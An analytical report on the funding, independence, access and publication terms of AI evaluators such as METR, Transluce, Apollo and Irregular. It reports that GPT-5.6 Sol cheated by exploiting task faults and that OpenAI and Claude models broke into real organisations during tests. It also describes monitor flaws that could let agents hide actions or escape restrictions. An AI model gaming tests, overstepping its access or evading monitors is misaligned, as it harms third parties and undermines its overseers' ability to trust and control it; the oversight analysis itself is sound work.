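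Even a well-funded evaluator can be short of staff. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement, apparently by someone at METR, that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development. They were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the assessments companies and governments requested. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), donations have since helped it hire researchers and an experienced chief operating officer, and turn some contractors into full-time staff.

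METR has open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it.

### METR's rules on money

METR names 17 donors or groups of donors on its website, but the list is incomplete and doesn't give amounts. Besides the Audacious Project, the named donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also recommended grants to METR.

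METR can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. The ban therefore covers gifts that an employee asks a fund or foundation to make, which is how many wealthy people donate.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, its reviews of developers' own assessments or its model evaluations. METR earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the EU AI Office, which it advises on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The contract is too small to make METR dependent on the Office.

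METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, disclosing any that remain. Donors who give through every.org, the donation platform METR recommends, have limited scope to steer METR's work. METR's *Why donate?* explains that the platform combines their gifts and passes them on without restrictions.

These rules don't let developers pay METR researchers' salaries, but they make an exception for tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other developers have given METR model access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering, including writing code.

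The distinction between donations and free tokens makes some sense, because METR can't spend tokens on rent or salaries and would have to run a developer's model anyway to test it. But free tokens still save METR money it would otherwise have to raise, and the developer decides whether to keep supplying them.

METR could afford to buy its own tokens for ordinary tests of released models. Running the hypothetical thousand-attempt evaluation on 20 models would cost $600,000, less than 1 per cent of its $71 million in recent commitments. Running the version with week-long tasks on 13 models would use up all $71 million. Longer tasks will therefore make METR more dependent on free tokens, even if its donors remain generous.

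### A stolen key and the cost of security

A theft in March 2026 gives some idea of how much free use a developer allows METR. An attacker stole an API key, the secret code that lets a program use a model, and ran publicly available models on METR's credits for three weeks. METR (2026) values the stolen credits, which the developer had provided for free, at about $600,000.

At that rate, a year's use would be worth over $10 million, more than METR's total spending in 2024. The thief's use shows that the developer allowed a very large number of tokens on a single key, but it doesn't show how many METR normally uses.

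METR was slow to notice the theft partly because its own evaluations also use huge numbers of tokens. It didn't pay for these tokens, so no bill alerted it, and it had no way to set a spending limit on that type of key. Having no limit helps evaluators run long tests but also makes a key more useful to a thief. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

In May a different group of attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR turned off nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

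METR responded by hiring a security lead, planning to hire a full-time security engineer, and buying more help from Calif, its security consultancy. If the lead and the engineer each earned about $240,000, near the top of METR's 2024 pay, they would cost almost half a million dollars a year before benefits. METR's donors have to pay for this security, which protects the model access that developers provide for free.

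Confidentiality also restricts how METR's staff work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. This limits leaks, but it also means fewer colleagues can check a result.

### The Frontier Risk Report

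METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. The report assessed how companies use AI agents internally, whereas most evaluations test one model shortly before release. METR wanted to know whether these internal agents could start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about what these models could do, how fast their models were progressing, and how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR supplied the staff and most of the tests. METR says its evidence on the models' abilities came from four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges. A METR researcher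 also spent three weeks working inside Anthropic.

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its private information METR could publish. Finally, METR wrote the public report, which combined the approved information with its own tests and published sources. The public report is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

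The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits based on their feedback, correcting details or adding information. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which companies could require approval of some of its reports.

A company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its private information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective, and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

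METR lists a second assessment exercise covering August to October 2026. It had already called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

For its next major evaluation, METR did need approval to publish. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve the published summary.

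OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version of the model, along with a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. It also shared the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the software that runs its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. METR supplied its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and the staff to run them and interpret the results.

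METR's own test didn't produce a reliable number, because the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tasks. Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) therefore based its conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art also on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities.

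METR's reliance on OpenAI for unpublished scores is a more serious form of dependence than its use of free tokens. METR could in principle buy more tokens to repeat its tests after release, but it needed OpenAI's scores to reach a conclusion before then. The scores may well have been accurate, but a reader who distrusts OpenAI has less reason to accept that conclusion than one based only on METR's own tests.

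OpenAI's right of approval seems to have had little effect on the text. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR also says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. OpenAI approved a summary stating that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

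Still, the agreement gave OpenAI a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR could publish the parts that relied only on information that had become public. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test in July 2026. METR published a brief independent investigation of the incident in August and took no payment for it. METR says it takes no payment for any of its risk assessment work. Its president, Chris Painter, later submitted written testimony about the incident to the US Senate.

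Donors therefore paid METR's staff to investigate an accident at a company with far more money. A fee from OpenAI would have been fairer to the donors, but it would have made OpenAI METR's client. A levy on developers or a government contract could pay for such work without making the developer under investigation a client.

An investigation also needs different resources from a test. An evaluator can ask to rerun a test that goes wrong, but investigators trying to find out why an AI agent misbehaved last month need records of what it did, and the developer usually holds most of them. In July, METR published its views on what access such investigations might require and how investigators should share their findings.

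### Staying on developers' good side

Lawrence Chan, discussing voluntary access to unreleased models, told Axios that evaluators must stay on companies' "good side". He didn't mention free tokens, but a developer in a dispute with METR could withdraw those as well as access. METR also uses the tokens for general research and engineering, so it could lose resources for work unrelated to that developer.

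METR acknowledges in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships with companies affected the project. Partly for that reason, it offered them a silent exit, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on abilities or safety.

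A careful author might have dropped the weak claims anyway. The lack of comparisons between companies is a greater loss, because a regulator would want to know if one company monitored its agents much less effectively than the others. METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises. Its detailed description of the compromises gives readers good reason to trust what it published, though they still can't judge the omitted material.

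METR can avoid these pressures by testing models without the developer's involvement, but it did so for only three of the 15 model evaluation reports on its list. Those three covered open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, and the other 12 were partnerships with developers. METR also measures the time horizons of some released models without writing a full report, so these figures understate its independent work.

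METR's position has been consistent for some time. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its earlier tests as informal pilots and acknowledged that companies had provided compute credits. It also said that third-party evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access, which METR did not yet have.

### Donors with ties to developers

METR argues that support from "a wide range of independent donors" keeps its evaluations trustworthy, but the number of donors doesn't prove this because two or three may give most of the money. METR's share of the Audacious grant was larger than the total contributions it received in 2024, although it may have received the grant over several years. According to the mapping of developers' system cards, many evaluators share the same few funders, so METR and its peers could lose funding at the same time.

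Some of METR's funders also have links to the companies it tests. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. METR's stated rule for donors bars donations from developers' employees but doesn't mention investors or former executives, who may have more money at stake than most employees.

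No evidence has emerged that either man has tried to influence METR's findings. A rule against donations from anyone who has made money from AI would exclude some of the people most willing to pay for safety research. A better remedy would be to publish how much each large donor gives and any major investment that donor has in a developer.

Critics of evaluation organisations often mention Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has funded both OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research. METR doesn't name it as a donor, but METR's list is incomplete, so a gift is still possible. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a second-hand record, lists a $10 million gift from the funder for RAND's work on Canary. If that is correct, the money went to METR's partner rather than to METR.

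Donors probably have less immediate power over METR than developers do, because METR could draw on its reserves while it looked for a new donor.

### Who has to prove that a model is safe

Some campaigners who want to ban superintelligence object to this type of evaluation. They argue that evaluators let developers continue until an outsider proves that a model is dangerous, when developers should have to prove that their work is safe. They also complain that charities and taxpayers pay for tests that the companies get for free, while no law requires the companies to act on bad results.

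The complaint about the law is partly out of date in Europe, where the Commission can now restrict or withdraw a model. It is much stronger in the United States, where METR's largest partners are based. A worrying report from METR can embarrass an American developer, but METR has no power to delay a release.

METR argues that people may not recognise the danger in time, so the world needs early warnings based on evidence and ways to check what developers are doing. This work would still be necessary if the law required developers to prove safety, since someone would have to check the proof. Critics could reply that a reassuring evaluation makes such a law less likely, but METR's published warnings could also help persuade legislators, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

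Some of METR's recent work already puts more of the burden on the developer. Anthropic has to set out its case in written reports on its models' risks, and METR has reviewed sections of the February and August 2026 editions for errors and gaps. However, Anthropic still provides the private evidence, and METR can't make another developer submit a report for review.

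## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it relied largely on the evidence Anthropic chose to send. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its offices and internal systems so they could look for evidence themselves. These staff are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer with nearly the same access as its employees. OpenAI promised the same kind of access but has so far agreed only to narrower projects.

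### The pledges of September 2026

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had recently alarmed the public.

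A promise of "employee-like" access is vague and means little until the developer specifies which kind of employee. A salesperson and a safety researcher are both employees, but only the researcher is likely to need the training code.

OpenAI published more detailed principles on 22 September. They centre on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is managing the risks of an activity adequately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case held up, whether staff had followed its conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. Under the principles, developers could also request redactions and would have time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

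### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

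Evaluators still have no access to customer data, communications protected by lawyer-client privilege, or details of the models' architecture (how a model's internal parts fit together). The first two have little to do with most safety questions, but architecture could matter more. METR would want to know if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning internally and less in readable text, because monitors that read the text would become less useful.

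METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's right to object when Anthropic removes material is an improvement on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary. If Anthropic removed a paragraph that METR considered essential, METR could tell readers that the published case was incomplete. The right is less useful when Anthropic never shares the information, since METR may not know that it exists.

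METR had already criticised Anthropic in public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk.

On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report. These reviews are a poor test of embedding evaluators, because Anthropic wrote the report before it announced the new access. A better test would be an assessment in which METR chose the question and found the evidence inside the company.

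### Anthropic's three tiers

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a system that Anthropic has been building since 2025.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow review | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, among others |
| Middle | More information | Without prior approval | No evaluator publicly identified |
| Highest | Close to that of an employee | Without prior approval, subject to narrow redactions | METR |

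A developer might want to approve what evaluators such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, publish, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could also help an attacker. But a right of approval also allows Anthropic to block a harmless sentence saying that the model's safeguards are inadequate. Redacting only the dangerous laboratory details would address the risk without removing that conclusion.

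Anthropic says evaluators of its most advanced models need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and the freedom to publish. The lowest tier lacks that freedom. Anthropic could reasonably use this tier for small pieces of work, but calling both SecureBio and METR external evaluators doesn't alone justify giving a SecureBio review the same weight as a METR assessment.

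Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Adding evaluators to the middle tier would probably increase independence more than adding them to the lowest, even if none of them worked in the company's offices.

### METR's conditions compared with what it received

In October, around the time of Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own proposal for assessing unreleased models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said outside researchers should ideally have access to the same code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar research, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR wanted to determine the worst outcomes a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause, which requires searching broadly for misbehaviour.

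Anthropic uses nearly the same standard in its offer, comparing METR's tools with those of its own risk assessors. Unlike Altman, it names a suitable job for the comparison. But if Anthropic's risk assessors lack access to a system, METR presumably does too, and could miss the same problems.

The ban on architectural details may also conflict with METR's request for training code, which often reveals a model's architecture. Anthropic could remove the relevant files or lines, but METR would then have to trust that the rest was enough to understand the training. How much this matters depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture".

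OpenAI's later agreement with METR falls further short. METR's first assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can sample versions of the model saved during the run, read records of its behaviour and choose its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

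### The dispute over publication

Researchers and evaluators had worried that developers would influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling sensitive information, according to a Reuters story that CNA carried on 15 October. Developers worried that embedded staff would take secrets to competitors, according to a later Reuters story on CNA, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

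METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a careless employee could reveal one company's methods to the other. METR limits its most sensitive information to the staff who need it, which protects the companies but makes it harder for METR to notice when one has solved a safety problem that the other still has.

In a trial at OpenAI, outside evaluators got deep access but under restrictive publication terms. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The two researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

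The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents escape security restrictions and act with all their user's permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently.

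OpenAI had good reason to keep a working attack secret until it had fixed the fault, but less reason to stop the evaluators from saying that they had left something out. Saying so needn't help an attacker, and readers would know that the summary was incomplete. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced projects with four organisations. The two not already mentioned in this report are Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory.

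| Assessor | Subject | Planned time | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control | Six people for four months | Access only to agreed models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not announced | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Not announced | A broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
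| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI said the projects supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord, but none appears to have announced embedded evaluators by early December.

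Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most extensive of the four projects. Its team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Six people will work on the project for four months, a total of 24 person-months, which is much more than a typical test before release but modest for a search through a large company's records.

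OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold data simply because they were unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Outsiders will struggle to check this promise, because an unfavourable record may also contain intellectual property. Apollo can at least explain publicly which questions it could not answer.

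The rules on conversations are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak with freely. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. If it couldn't get the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it also gives an anxious employee little reason to come forward.

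Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce's staff can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected evaluations and many records from earlier runs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

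Transluce takes no payment for the project, but OpenAI covers the compute and supplies the devices and workspace. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes over access and redactions, so Transluce can appeal to someone other than the managers whose work it is assessing. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and the public can't see the findings about internal-only models.

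That restriction removes much of the advantage of working inside the company. An internal model may be more capable than any released one, and the public has no other way to learn about its behaviour. OpenAI could have protected its plans by delaying publication until the model's release or by letting Transluce report the behaviour without naming the model.

Goodfire's project is closer to technical assistance than to an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, and will publish some of what they learn. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such a relationship can produce useful work, but it would be odd to cite Goodfire as a neutral judge of OpenAI's safety.

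OpenAI has told its critics that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Boise State Public Radio quotes Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, as saying that assessors get the tools and models most relevant to important safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

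These answers are a reasonable defence of a first trial, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Critics note that none of the assessors has access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees discuss their work. thezvi also observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, even though OpenAI's September principles called for such checks. Transluce and OpenAI plan to come closer to this in early 2027, with a study of about eight weeks that includes how test results influence decisions to release a model.

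Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of its subject. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the magazine bases its argument largely on terms that the assessors published.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Before the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outsiders on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators.

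The stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi, who takes no position on whether it justified them. The three researchers say OpenAI is retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

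The two accounts could both be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that the company is giving evaluators too little access. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether the dismissals were fair. The three researchers' criticism of OpenAI's terms doesn't depend on that, because anyone can compare the terms with the promise.

The dismissals could still affect the assessments. Embedded evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, and employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with outsiders may say less. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a clear list of what employees may tell an assessor without permission. Anthropic's rule is easier for a nervous employee to follow because it allows sharing by default and lists the exceptions.

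### How far METR resembles a bank examiner

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, though not the balance of power. Both kinds of examiner can read internal documents and question staff before a problem reaches the public.

A bank examiner works for a public authority. In the United States, for example, examiners of national banks work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency funded mainly by compulsory fees on banks. A bank can complain about an examiner but can't end the examination. If the examiner finds a serious problem, the agency can order the bank to correct it.

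METR is a nonprofit funded by donors, so its staff are financially independent of Anthropic. But they work there at Anthropic's invitation, and no American law obliges it to keep them. METR also cannot order changes. Its main sanction is publishing its findings, which bank examiners generally cannot do because their reports on individual banks are confidential.

Anthropic's size is another difficulty. It had 3,000 employees in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025), and has probably grown since. At that headcount, six evaluators would mean one for every 500 employees. Interviewing each of the 3,000 for half an hour would take 1,500 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for the whole METR team.

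Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar objection in Global Security Mag: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had this problem on a smaller scale. They spent only six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

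Krell's objection holds for a complete audit, but METR doesn't need to inspect every team. Most employees in sales or recruitment know little about whether a model might escape control. The trial at OpenAI shows that two people can find serious faults in three weeks if they concentrate on one system. Six people should therefore be able to test some of Anthropic's most important safety claims. They can't give much assurance about areas they don't reach, so METR should name those areas in its reports.

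A larger team would be affordable. Six people paid $243,560 each, METR's highest salary in 2024, would cost about $1.5 million a year before benefits. Thirty people, or one for every 100 employees at Anthropic's 2025 size, would cost about $7.3 million, roughly a tenth of the commitments METR announced in August. Finding 30 people with the right skills and persuading Anthropic to admit them would probably be harder than raising the money.

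### Secured remote environments

An evaluator can examine a model closely without working in the developer's office. The secure-access framework by Hurel and her co-authors is meant to reduce the risk of theft and tampering that deeper access brings.

In a secured remote environment, the developer keeps the weights on isolated machines. The evaluator logs in from elsewhere to run experiments, which may include inspecting the model's internal activations. The system records what the evaluator does and prevents large files from leaving. A reviewer checks results before the evaluator takes them out. The developer can require different people to approve access and exports, to limit the damage one dishonest person could do.

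This would suit an evaluator in London who needs to study an American model for months. It would also let a small organisation contribute a specialist for a few days without paying for travel or relocation. But whoever controls the exports could delay an embarrassing result, so the agreement would need a deadline for the review and a short list of permitted reasons for refusal. The activity logs could reveal the evaluator's private test questions unless the developer agreed not to read the logs.

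Most of the additional cost would be labour. If two engineers, each paid $240,000 a year, took six months to build the environment, they would cost $240,000, eight times the token bill for the hypothetical thousand-attempt test. If the developer reused the environment for 20 evaluations, that would fall to $12,000 per evaluation, plus maintenance and staff to review exports. The developer would be the natural choice to build it because it controls the machines, though a regulator could specify the design.

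METR and Redwood have evaluated advanced AI systems on site, using OpenAI's devices in its offices, and Transluce's pilot uses a similar arrangement. It is less clear whether any developer has offered full remote access to an unreleased frontier model, including its internals, rather than ordinary API access.

### Double blind evaluation

In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't see the evaluator's questions and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. This setup protects both the test and the model, whereas a secured remote environment mainly protects the model.

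The method depends on hardware that can keep data private even from the machine's owner. In a typical design, the developer loads the model into a protected part of the machine, and the hardware produces a signed attestation of the software running there. The evaluator checks the attestation and sends encrypted questions that only the protected software can decrypt. The model answers them inside the protected area, and the software encrypts the answers before returning them.

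The pilot with Google's Gemini put the idea into practice. One general difficulty is proving that the model in the protected area is the one the developer plans to release. A developer could commit in advance to a digital fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator could compare this fingerprint with the attestation, and someone would have to check it again at release.

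Secrecy also has practical disadvantages. If the developer's engineers can't see the questions or answers, they can't easily help when a fault in the setup lowers the model's score. They also can't watch for misuse, which matters if the evaluator has switched off the safeguards and is asking about biological weapons. A developer may therefore want to vet the evaluator more carefully than for an ordinary test.

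Double blind testing needs suitable hardware, engineers to adapt the model's software to it, and someone on the evaluator's side who can check the attestation. Tokens still cost money because the model uses compute to answer. Sharing the setup among many evaluations would greatly reduce the setup cost of each one, as with a remote environment. A small evaluator probably couldn't justify building its own system for a single test.

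The method is best suited to tests whose questions must stay secret, such as a government's classified questions about cyberattacks or a private set of biology tasks. But evaluators can't use it to find out whether staff ignored a warning or switched off a monitor. For that, they still need access to the company's records and employees. METR now has that access at Anthropic, while the assessors at OpenAI have only some of it.

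## Commercial evaluators hired by developers

METR doesn't charge Anthropic or OpenAI for its assessments, but developers also pay companies to test their models. These companies can grow quickly because they can raise money from investors and charge more when demand rises. But their clients choose them and often decide who sees the results. Several developers may also hire the same company, as four did with Irregular. In 2026, a fault in Irregular's test environment let those four developers' models break into real organisations.

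### What developers buy

Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company formerly known as Pattern Labs, builds simulated company networks and measures how well models can attack them. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a job typically takes 48 to 72 hours and involves thousands of simulations, some on the new model and some on another for comparison. A developer that built its own simulated networks would avoid the fee, but it would have to employ specialists even between releases.

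Developers also pay for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, does this to leading models before release, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). EquiStamp builds tests to order, and its head has described a job that would require it to buy expensive unpublished software flaws first. To accept such work, a company needs capital or a client willing to pay in advance.

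Vals AI sells benchmarks that it develops with specialists from real professional tasks, such as analysing financial documents. According to CNBC, it grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. In August it raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). Vals AI claims that its revenue is eight times the total for 2025 and that it has twice as many customers (Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*). If those figures cover comparable periods, the average customer now pays about four times as much, so losing one would mean losing more revenue.

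Most of this growth adds little to the supply of safety testing, because Vals AI mainly measures how useful models are in the workplace. Its staff could probably use the same skills to test whether models can help with dangerous biology or cyberattacks, but someone would have to pay for that.

Apollo Research, which is studying whether OpenAI's models undermine their own controls, is harder to classify because its current legal form and income are unconfirmed. CNBC lists it among evaluators that mostly operate as nonprofits, but it could be an exception. The share of its income that comes from developers would be a better indicator of its independence than its legal form, because a nonprofit can also depend on fees.

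### Accenture's two kinds of business with Anthropic

The largest announced purchase is Anthropic's deal with the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's annual allocation. But the expected investment isn't a binding commitment, and it is unclear how much of the money would pay for tests of Anthropic's own models.

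Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources (AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). The deal is non-exclusive, so Accenture can offer similar services to other developers (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). Taking on more clients would reduce Accenture's dependence on Anthropic, but more developers would then rely on the same evaluator.

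Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a business group to help other firms use Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture, its parent company, could find Claude services harder to sell.

On the day Anthropic announced the Faculty deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, wrote in a public letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears not to meet that standard. It could still meet the standard of financial and operational independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), because a large consultancy could survive losing Anthropic's business.

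The researchers' test is better, because even a company that could survive losing a client has a reason to avoid losing one. But if applied strictly, it would exclude most big consultancies, which are among the few organisations that could hire hundreds of evaluators quickly.

Faculty's access and publication rights also appear weaker than METR's. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in mid-October that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage and had more limited terms.

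### One test environment and four developers

Anthropic started checking its past cyber tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Those six runs used Irregular's test environment.

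Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one test, the fictional company that the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Models came across real systems and treated them as part of the exercise.

Irregular had used the same kind of test for several clients. The other three developers learned about the problem from Irregular.

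| Developer | When it learned of the problem | When it confirmed it publicly | Real organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July | Three |
| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | One |
| Meta | Late July | First week of August | One |
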